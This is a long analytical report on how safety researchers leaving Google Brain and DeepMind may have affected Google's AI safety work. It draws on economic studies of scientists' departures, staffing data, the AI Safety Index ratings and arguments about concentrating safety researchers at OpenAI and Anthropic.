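The nearest precedent is the 2022 transfer of Responsible Innovation, a small team that served as Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. WIRED reported in January 2024, in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, that some members had feared the move would lead them to protect Google more than its customers. By then the team had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, according to four people whose accounts OODA Loop relayed under the same title. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

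The staff of 2026 have some reason to worry because of that precedent, but one case is not enough to conclude that the global affairs division weakens the teams it receives. Responsible Innovation's difficulties came about two years after its transfer and could have had other causes. A better test is whether the 90 staff still get access to new Gemini models early enough to delay a release, and whether they can report a serious problem to someone outside the division that manages Google's relations with governments.

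### The risks of relying on one unit

The AGI safety team was not part of the September transfer. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, mention its access to Google's most advanced models, information about how Google trained them and large amounts of computing power. A separate safety laboratory would have to negotiate for all of these. A small group within the team once did much of the work on the Frontier Safety Framework, which now involves many teams across the company.

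With one main group, however, a mistake about research direction can go uncorrected for a long time. For years Shah's team avoided work on Google's current models because it believed they were poor guides to future dangers. The team has since changed its mind and set up a new area, Deep Alignment, to work with Gemini's developers. Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to useful research on present ones. Gemini Safety was working on current models throughout, but with different aims. A second AGI safety team with different views might have started sooner.

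Reliance on one unit also exposes Google's safety research to disputes unrelated to research. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years and helped invent the technique of steering a model through its activations, resigned over the deal in June. According to Nolan, he had argued against it inside the company for months and sought Dean's support. Dean has now left too. These losses came while the laboratory's ratio of hires to departures among researchers and engineers was falling, to roughly two to one according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026).

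Good research also has little effect unless the people who build the models use it. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that putting safety measures into practice in a company with competing demands is now a greater challenge than working out which measures to take. The team depends on Gemini's developers for this. Since August, those developers and the safety researchers have had the same head, whose stated priority is to deliver new Gemini models. That could make it easier to get safety measures adopted, but it also lets one executive settle a conflict between safety and a release date, and that executive is closer to Google's commercial management than DeepMind was before.

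Even if Amodei and Olah had stayed and built a stronger safety group at Google Brain, the 2023 merger would have placed it under the same management as DeepMind's team. Google might then have had more safety researchers with a wider range of opinions, but it would still have had only one laboratory.

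## Studies of what happens to a group when its leading scientists leave

Nobody can observe how Google Brain would have developed if Amodei and Olah had stayed, but economists have studied similar losses in other sciences, where there are enough cases to compare groups that lost a leading scientist with groups that did not.

The main difficulty in these studies is that people do not resign at random. Olah left after concluding that Google probably wasn't the best place for his plan. If interpretability research at Google Brain then declined, the cause could be his absence or whatever made Google seem less suited to his plan, and it would be hard to separate the two by studying ordinary resignations. Economists therefore look for groups that lost scientists for reasons unrelated to how the group was doing, such as a sudden death or a political purge.

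These studies compare researchers who lost a leading colleague with similar researchers who lost nobody. Suppose the first group published A₁ papers per year before the loss and A₂ per year afterwards, while the second published B₁ and B₂ in the same periods. The simplest estimate of the loss's effect is (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁). Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the growth of the whole field. Google Brain has no obvious comparison group.

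### Close collaborators

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 scientists, from a list of 10,349 elite American life scientists, who had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They had coauthored papers with 5,267 other researchers at medical schools. The economists counted each coauthor's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals, and matched almost every coauthor with a similar coauthor of an elite scientist who was still alive.

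After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline was gradual and became statistically significant only after three or four years. The economists thought the coauthors might take that long to use up the star's last ideas or to reach their next grant application.

On average, the coauthors had last written a paper with the star about nine years earlier, so most had not simply lost a partner on a current project. They also didn't seem to miss the star's connections, since coauthors of stars who had sat on government funding panels did no worse than others. Closeness of subject mattered more, and the estimated effect was 12.2% for the quarter of coauthors whose research overlapped most with the star's. Coauthors of heavily cited stars also lost more, while those of especially well-funded stars did not. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors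 had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they called their case for this circumstantial.

Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, found larger losses in Nazi Germany. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics from universities, including about 13 to 18% of physicists, chemists and mathematicians in the first two years. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a remaining scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Output fell even when Waldinger excluded papers written with the dismissed coauthor. But scientists who had not published with the dismissed coauthor in the four years before the dismissal lost no productivity.

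The two studies reach different conclusions about old partnerships, but the partnerships at Google Brain were recent. Both studies therefore predict a loss for Olah's closest collaborators there, especially Carter, Schubert and Mordvintsev, who worked on the same subject.

Such a loss would be hard to see in the publication record. For a group that produced seven safety papers a year, a fall of 8% is about half a paper a year. If the decline also took three or four years to build up, the effect of Olah's move in 2018 would have been clearest in 2021 or 2022, when the dismissals from the Ethical AI team could also have reduced output. The paper counts for 2019 and 2020 would be too early to show most of the effect.

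Schubert and Carter followed their collaborator out of Google, which a dead scientist's coauthors cannot do. The move probably protected their own productivity, but Google lost all of their later work instead of a small percentage of it.

### Colleagues down the corridor

Most people at Google Brain had never written a paper with Amodei or Olah. The German dismissals are the best evidence on what happens to colleagues who were not coauthors, because departments' losses ranged from nobody to more than half their staff.

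Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed in departments with dismissals published about as much as those in departments without them. This held when he counted only people in the same speciality as colleagues, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department. He also considered whether the remaining scientists had offset the loss by taking over their dismissed colleagues' laboratories, but the result was the same for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who seldom needed laboratories. In the published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), he concluded that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers.

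*Superstar Extinction* gives some support to this. About 12% of the coauthors worked at the same institution as the star who died, and their output fell no more than that of coauthors elsewhere. The economists warned that a university might have compensated its own staff for the death, which would hide a local effect.

These results predict that Google Brain researchers working on other subjects would have carried on much as before. The robustness research did continue, but Google Brain was also gaining people in that field, so this is weak evidence for the prediction. Publications also don't capture everything colleagues do for each other. A German professor could keep publishing without persuading anyone in the department that the subject was respectable. Olah spent a long time doing that kind of persuading for *Concrete Problems*, and neither study would detect its loss.

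The dismissals did harm the German departments. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18% of the profession but had produced 47% of its output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors. David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, said there was "really none any more" when the Nazi education minister asked him how mathematics was faring there without Jewish influence.

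When leading scientists leave, a group therefore loses the work they take with them and may also see a decline among those who stay. These studies suggest that the first loss was much larger for Google Brain, so most of the damage would be research by Olah, Amodei and those who followed them that Google no longer owned.

### Students and junior researchers

The same dismissals had a much larger effect on students. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) traced 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. It measured department quality by professors' citations, and used the dismissals to separate the effect of good teachers from the tendency of good students to seek them out.

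Students who lost good professors in 1933 were still worse off decades later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of about 19%, and career citations by 6.3, from an average of 11.

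One explanation for the contrast, from the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, is that young researchers depend on the people around them because they don't yet belong to a professional network outside their university, while established professors do. The life scientists' coauthors also fit this pattern, since a star's death affected them less the more experienced they were, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero after about 25 years in their careers.

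Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018, many of them for technology companies. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The professors chose to leave, so the cause is less certain than in Waldinger's study, but Gofman and Jin found that local or university-wide problems were unlikely to explain the result.

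Google Brain trained researchers, although it awarded no degrees. Olah arrived as an intern, and Adebayo led the work on saliency maps during a residency. If the German pattern holds, Olah's departure would most affect the interns, residents and new staff who might have learned interpretability from him. Many of them would never have appeared in Google Brain's records, because they would have gone to OpenAI or chosen another subject. The loss would affect Google years later, when it wanted experienced people to lead such research and had to hire them from elsewhere.

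The harm to these junior researchers was probably smaller than in Germany. Waldinger points out that most of the dismissed professors emigrated immediately, which made it extremely difficult to keep supervising their students. A young researcher in California could apply to OpenAI or follow the circuits work through its public chat channel.

### The subject left behind

A group that loses its experts on a subject can still recover if newcomers take up that subject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They defined a small subfield around each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, using a program to find papers on similar subjects in the medical literature. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star scientist with about 31,000 whose stars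 were still alive.

The number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Much of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and mostly didn't cite the star. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Hardly any of the stars had been in a position to block them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the main government funding panels and three had edited journals. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Newcomers also arrived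 more slowly where the remaining researchers formed a tight group.

Olah was still alive and leading interpretability research from another company after he left Google Brain, which weakens the optimistic view that his departure opened up the subject there to people with new ideas. Anyone at Google who wanted to study individual neurons would have had to compete with him, without the advantage of working beside him. Interpretability researchers were also few and closely connected, and those conditions discouraged newcomers in the life sciences.

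The result is also hard to apply to one employer, because the newcomers in the study could work anywhere. If a dozen university researchers had taken up circuits research in 2019, the subject would have recovered without Google Brain producing any more papers. The study is therefore better evidence about how a field fares than about the laboratory that lost its star, and its authors advise against applying it to sciences organised differently from the one they studied.

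### Employees who join or found a competitor

Studies of companies are closer to Google's case in that the people who leave go on to work for someone else, but they are weaker evidence because the departures are voluntary.

*Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used census records to study American legal services firms. Highly paid employees were less likely to leave, but those who did were more likely than other leavers to start a new firm. A firm suffered more when its employees founded a competitor than when they joined an established one, even after the researchers allowed for measurable differences in the employees' quality.

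Their explanation depends on complementary assets, meaning everything besides a person's own knowledge that makes it valuable, such as equipment, clients, working methods and skilled colleagues. An established firm already has these, but a founder has to recreate them, and the easiest way is to take some from the old employer. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009), illustrated this with Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight researchers founded after leaving Shockley Semiconductor. Fairchild later lost staff to start-ups, and Gordon Moore, one of its founders, recalled that the first group to leave took Fairchild's manufacturing "recipes".

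By 2009, seven years before Amodei left, Google was reportedly developing a program to identify employees who might resign. The company was concerned that talented people could no longer have as much effect there as when it was smaller.

The moves from Google Brain have features of both categories. OpenAI already existed, which suggests the milder kind of loss. But it was still new in 2016, and Schubert and Carter followed Olah to his team there much as a founder's old colleagues might. Amodei and Olah later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so on this theory OpenAI was harmed more than Google. The comparison with lawyers is also limited, because a departing lawyer may take clients, and therefore income, while Google Brain's safety research had no clients.

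Some knowledge may be worth little to the employer that loses it. Ganco (2013) found that rival firms have difficulty acquiring complex knowledge through hiring. It also found that existing organisations may underuse this knowledge, and that employees may take it with them when they start their own companies. Olah's research may be an example, since it depended on close collaboration and grew into a larger programme only after he left Google.

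*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg and colleagues, 2008) found that leading analysts at investment banks performed worse after changing employers, and that their performance stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was larger for analysts who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Part of what looked like individual talent had depended on the old firm's colleagues and resources.

If researchers' performance depends on their employer, Google's loss is harder to estimate from the work they did after leaving. Olah had his own team at OpenAI, so his success there would probably overstate what he would have produced at Google Brain without one.

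Companies can also gain from the people they lose. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010) found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of companies that had hired their former employees. The usual explanation is that friends keep talking after one of them changes jobs. In an example from Google Brain, Carter and others at Google wrote the article on activation atlases with Olah, who was by then at OpenAI. But the benefit depended on somebody at Google still working on the subject, and it would have shrunk when Carter left as well.

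*Let them go?* argues that losing employees to competitors can raise a firm's status, though it acknowledges earlier findings that such losses disrupt coordination, raise recruitment costs and increase the risk of failure. Google may have gained some prestige as the former employer of well-known safety researchers, but that would not make up for any research it lost.

### How far the comparison holds

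The studies' predictions are least reliable for the smallest groups at Google Brain. An average for 5,267 coauthors can be precise even though individual coauthors vary widely. But Olah had only a handful of close collaborators at Google, and one person's illness, promotion or change of interest could outweigh an effect of 8%. The studies can make a large or small loss more plausible, but they cannot be used to calculate the loss for this group.

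Research on circuits had also barely begun in 2018, so there were few possible successors and little existing work to decline. The life scientists who died, by contrast, left behind established subfields in a profession with more than 200,000 medical-school researchers who might take over. Any loss to Google would have been mostly future growth, which a study of established subjects would tend to underestimate.

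German universities, however, struggled to replace the professors they lost, partly because the states did not want to pay a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary at the same time. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were empty, when normal retirements would have left two or three vacant. Google did not have this constraint. A temporary gap in its safety research could be due to Olah's departure, but the longer the gap lasted, the more it would reflect Google's choices about what to fund.

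The departing researchers also kept publishing, and Olah's group put its work in Distill, where anyone could read it. *Superstar Extinction* suggests that when a star scientist dies, the main loss to collaborators is the star's ideas. If so, Google's remaining researchers should have suffered less than those collaborators, because they could still read their former colleagues' new work. But they did lose daily conversations and practical help, which articles cannot replace.

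Finally, professors have more control over their research than company employees do. A biologist whose collaborator dies can usually continue with the same subject. At Google, a manager could move the remaining staff to other work once the main advocate had left. The departure of three people might then end a line of research that would have continued, more slowly, at a university.

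## Where safety researchers have moved since, and how outsiders rate the companies

Engineers have moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic far more often than in the other direction, and some safety researchers have made the same move. Google DeepMind also scores below Anthropic and OpenAI in the best-known outside rating of AI companies' safety practices. Both facts fit the idea that Google never made up for its early losses of safety researchers. But the staffing data hardly distinguish safety researchers from other engineers, and the rating mostly measures policy and disclosure.

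### Engineers leaving for Anthropic

The most widely quoted figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose database covers more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, as to move the other way. Retention differed much less. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

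The 11-to-1 ratio may partly reflect the sizes of the two companies. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at each were equally likely to switch to the other, five would leave DeepMind for every one who left Anthropic, even though neither company was the more attractive employer. SignalFire's researchers acknowledged that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving staff was "ripe for movement", but they still found the scale of the shift striking. When the firm published new figures that August, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were so small and young that their retention was hard to judge.

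Newer data cover a narrower group. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22.

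The fall from 12 to two may be exaggerated. Google merged its two laboratories in April 2023, at the start of the quarter with the higher figure. If Zeki counted Google Brain staff as new arrivals when they changed their employer's name on their public profiles, the merger would have inflated that figure.

Neither company reported separate figures for safety researchers. Zeki found that specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of Google DeepMind's leavers but 15.6% of its new staff. That category could include people who study how to supervise language models as well as people who make them faster. The current and former employees Nolan interviewed blamed the departures on rivals' pay offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, but did not cite safety.

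In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and imposed a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. This could have affected safety researchers more than most, because robustness research often consists of finding such weaknesses. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

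The most famous people to leave Google in 2026 were not safety researchers, so their exits are not evidence about its safety research. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him, much as Schubert and Carter had followed Olah.

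### Safety researchers who changed employers

The table lists prominent people who worked on safety in the broad sense. Information about where they went comes mainly from their own announcements and press reports at the time.

| Date | Person | Move | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2020 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and others | OpenAI to Anthropic, as founders | AGI safety, interpretability, language models |
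| About January 2021 | Jan Leike | DeepMind to OpenAI | Scalable oversight |
| 2022 | Ian Goodfellow | Apple to DeepMind | Adversarial examples |
| By 2024 | Neel Nanda | Anthropic to DeepMind | Mechanistic interpretability |
| December 2023 | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind to the British government | Scalable oversight |
| About 2024 | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Theory of neural networks |
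| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic | Scalable oversight |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic | Reinforcement learning, alignment |
| March 2025 | Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Attacks on AI systems |
| January 2026 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic | Responses to users in distress |
| June 2026 | Alex Turner | Resigned from Google DeepMind | Steering models through their activations |

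Carlini's move matters most for Google Brain's legacy. He had worked there on the bird-and-bicycle contest, in the robustness group that was growing when Olah left. By 2026 he was the lead author of a study of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had therefore attracted leading researchers from both of Google Brain's strong safety subjects. The early departures contributed indirectly, because Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic.

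Sohl-Dickstein is a borderline case. He is best known for early work on diffusion models, which generate images, but at Google Brain he also published on adversarial examples and worked with Gilmer on the 2017 method for comparing network layers.

Google Brain and DeepMind both lost safety researchers. Leike, one of DeepMind's authors on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, left years before the two labs merged.

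OpenAI suffered the largest documented loss. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and public critic of OpenAI who had quit that April. By his own estimate, about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". The company said it was proud of its safety record.

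Schulman was among those who left. He joined Anthropic, which then employed three of the six researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems*, but he stayed only about six months. Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within about a week in February 2026 and warned of the risks.

A list of well-known researchers who left probably overstates Google's losses, because journalists write about a senior researcher who joins Anthropic but rarely about a new graduate who joins Google DeepMind. Google's AGI safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024. The new staff may have had less experience than Irving or Carlini, but the available data don't show whether they did.

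### How many people work on safety

The companies reveal little about the size of their safety teams. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked them how many full-time technical safety staff they had. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported at least ten people.

The most detailed outside estimate, from September 2025, is that the equivalent of 620 full-time people did technical safety research at 68 active organisations. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, for a combined 85, or about 14% of the total.

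These figures are probably too low. The compiler partly inferred them from published research and agreed that the companies might have more people. Google DeepMind's figure is at the bottom of the 30 to 50 range that its own AGI safety team gave a year earlier. OpenAI's is close to Kokotajlo's count from 2024. If the three companies had twice as many safety researchers and the other figures were correct, their share would be about 24%.

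But the compiler also missed people outside the companies. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten on the list, and objected that many safety researchers work for organisations that don't describe themselves that way. So the companies' share could be close to 14% even if their own numbers are much too low. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

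By these estimates, most of the field works outside the three companies, which limits how much a few moves between the companies can change the field's total size. The companies' researchers may still have disproportionate influence, since they can study the most capable models before anyone else.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then used this evidence to grade each company in the domains they knew best. They graded the companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them against one another, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

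The institute converts letter grades into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and zero for an F. It averages the experts' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
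| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic has scored highest in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Its lead over Google DeepMind was 0.58 points in the first edition (2024) and 0.65 in the latest. The letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the last two editions, but its score fell by only 0.03.

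Disclosure explains some of the larger changes in the ratings. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which credited OpenAI with a detailed specification of how its models should behave, more information about outside testing, regular reports of misuse and a full response to the institute's survey. By December Google DeepMind had cut OpenAI's lead by about a third, from 0.34 points to 0.23. The two improvements that the winter edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed for Google DeepMind, completing the survey and sharing details of its whistleblower policy, required no new safety research.

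### The small part that concerns research

Only two of the 37 indicators directly measure safety research. One covers each company's own technical publications, and the other covers the money, mentoring and model access it gives outside researchers. Both are in the existential safety domain, which also includes indicators for each company's overall strategy and its monitoring of AI systems used by its own staff.

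| Domain, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Google DeepMind scores a total of 3.6 points below Anthropic across the six domains when these letter grades are converted into numbers. Governance and accountability accounts for 1.3 points of that difference, and existential safety for only 0.3, or about a twelfth. These figures are approximate because the letter grades are rounded.

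The governance gap has little to do with who left Google Brain. When experts rate governance, they consider a company's legal structure and how it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its directors. Amodei and Olah could not have given Google such a structure by staying in its research group.

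The institute's list of publications is more relevant. It covers technical work that might help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 |

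Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, five years after Olah left Google Brain. If those early departures had left Google far behind, the gap would probably have appeared before 2025. Anthropic's rapid growth and Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules are more likely causes. The AGI safety team was growing when the count fell from 13 papers to 11 in 2024, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people were doing the research.

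The list's coverage may also have affected the trend. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it. The companies rank differently in a larger tracker of safety papers, which includes 107 papers with at least one Google DeepMind author, 74 with an OpenAI author and 51 with an Anthropic author. Many of those papers came from projects led by other organisations, and Google DeepMind's total fell to 42 when the tracker assigned each paper to a single organisation.

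Even good research may not earn a company a high grade. One expert on the 2026 panel criticised using interpretability as a main safety strategy, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that studying a model's internals ignores how people use the model. On that view, keeping Olah's line of research would have done little to raise Google's ratings.

### Old departures and recent grades

The index cannot show whether Google's safety research got worse after the early departures, because nobody graded the laboratories in 2015. Its first edition appeared 20 months after the merger and more than eight years after Amodei left, and it has no grade for Google Brain.

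Anthropic is also an awkward benchmark, since it might not exist if Amodei and Olah had stayed at Google. Some of its current 0.65-point lead comes from what the founders built after they left. The same practices might never have developed inside Google, so the gap doesn't measure what Google lost.

Judging by OpenAI's recent scores, the ratings are unlikely to reflect the departure of two or three people a decade earlier. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, OpenAI lost about 14 AGI safety researchers within months in 2024, several times as many as Google Brain lost between 2016 and 2018. Those exits may partly explain OpenAI's low score that December, but by the following July its score had risen from 1.32 to 2.10 and it had overtaken Google DeepMind.

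The existential safety grades are the index's closest comparison of current research. Google DeepMind's D is one step below Anthropic's D+, which is little evidence that Google's AGI safety research is now far behind. But the experts thought all three leading companies lacked an adequate plan for controlling very capable AI, and it is hard to distinguish between their research programmes when the grades are all so low.

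## Whether gathering safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped the field

The departures from Google Brain could still have helped the field if the researchers who left did better work together than they would have done apart. They gathered at OpenAI from 2016 and at Anthropic from 2021. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this concentration was good, and one of the fullest lists of its dangers comes from a philosopher who joined Anthropic despite them.

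### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

By 2020 OpenAI had given Amodei and Olah much of what Google Brain never had: safety teams, some of the largest language models in the world, and senior positions. Both men still left. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure that December, it said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products.

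In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling AI. He had helped build GPT-3, which OpenAI sold. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that he thought it more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He was running a competitor by then, so he had an interest in presenting the break as a matter of principle.

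If his account is right, gathering safety researchers in one company achieves little when other people control its direction. Anthropic's researchers were also its founders, so the company was a better test of what such a group could do.

### The case for one strong centre

Much of the argument for concentrating safety researchers appears in replies to Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a post from about late 2024. Xu urged more of them to consider Google DeepMind. He granted that Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, and that a researcher at Google DeepMind would face more politics and bureaucracy and might get less done.

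One reader replied that strong researchers may be more productive when many work in one place, because they learn from each other and criticise each other's work. This reader also guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per person. Another reader, who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence Google DeepMind and Anthropic, considered Google DeepMind too large and diffuse to change. Anthropic still fell short of this reader's standard for a good safety culture, but it seemed fixable, and having at least one good company seemed valuable.

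The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related case in November 2025, when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He argued in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that leading AI companies can do useful things that outsiders cannot easily do, such as studying alarming behaviour in the most capable models, publishing safety research on those models, and showing other companies that a precaution is practical. He judged that the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it, but warned that a fair comparison must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company did not exist.

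Whether a researcher does more good at the strongest safety group or at a weaker one depends on how safety work fails. One of Xu's readers distinguished two possibilities. In an O-ring process, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one bad component ruins everything, so a few good researchers achieve little at a company that is careless elsewhere. In a Swiss-cheese process, every layer of protection has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up, so an extra layer is useful even at a careless company.

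A calculation shows how much the answer can change. Suppose two companies each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster without safety researchers, and 20 researchers are available. If the two risks *p₁* and *p₂* are independent, the chance that both avoid disaster is *(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*. The figures below are invented.

| How a team reduces its own company's risk | All 20 at one company | Ten at each |
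|---|---|---|
| The first ten matter most (10 people cut it to 10%, 20 to 8%) | 74% safe | 81% safe |
| A large team is needed (10 people cut it to 18%, 20 to 5%) | 76% safe | 67% safe |

If the large team in the second row publishes its methods, and the other company uses them to cut its risk to 10%, the chance that both avoid disaster rises to about 86%. The case for concentrating researchers is therefore much stronger if their results spread, as three of the best-known results from OpenAI and Anthropic did.

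### Three methods that spread

Learning from human preferences spread the furthest. OpenAI and DeepMind ran the 2017 backflip experiment together, so it did not depend on having all the researchers in one company. But OpenAI then had enough people to keep developing the method and apply it to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year, and Google and Anthropic trained their chatbots with versions of it.

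This success also supports the opposite case. A method for making AI systems do what people want made language models far easier to sell, and ChatGPT's popularity led Google to declare a "code red". If OpenAI's safety researchers get credit for the method's spread, its contribution to the race between companies should count too. Google might have developed a similar method if Amodei had stayed, but it would have had less reason to rush a chatbot to market.

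The revival of mechanistic interpretability is a better example of what a centre can do. Olah took the work from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, where he had more colleagues and could study commercial language models. Google DeepMind later took up the subject under Nanda, who had worked with Olah. But ideas also came from outside the centre. In autumn 2023, a group outside the big companies and a team at Anthropic each published a paper applying sparse autoencoders to language models, within weeks of each other.

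Google's team improved those autoencoders and then found them disappointing in practical tasks. It helped to have a second group at that point, because Google's team had less invested in the original programme than Anthropic's and could change direction independently. The field did not have to wait for Anthropic's researchers, who might have reached the same conclusion.

The third example is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company had to have specified safeguards in place. If it could not provide them in time, it would pause. The safeguards were grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025. Its safeguards included programs meant to block help with weapons by checking what users ask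 and what the model answers.

Other companies followed, and by March 2025 twelve, including Anthropic, had published policies of this general kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original. It also pointed to new laws in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, which all require developers to publish such frameworks.

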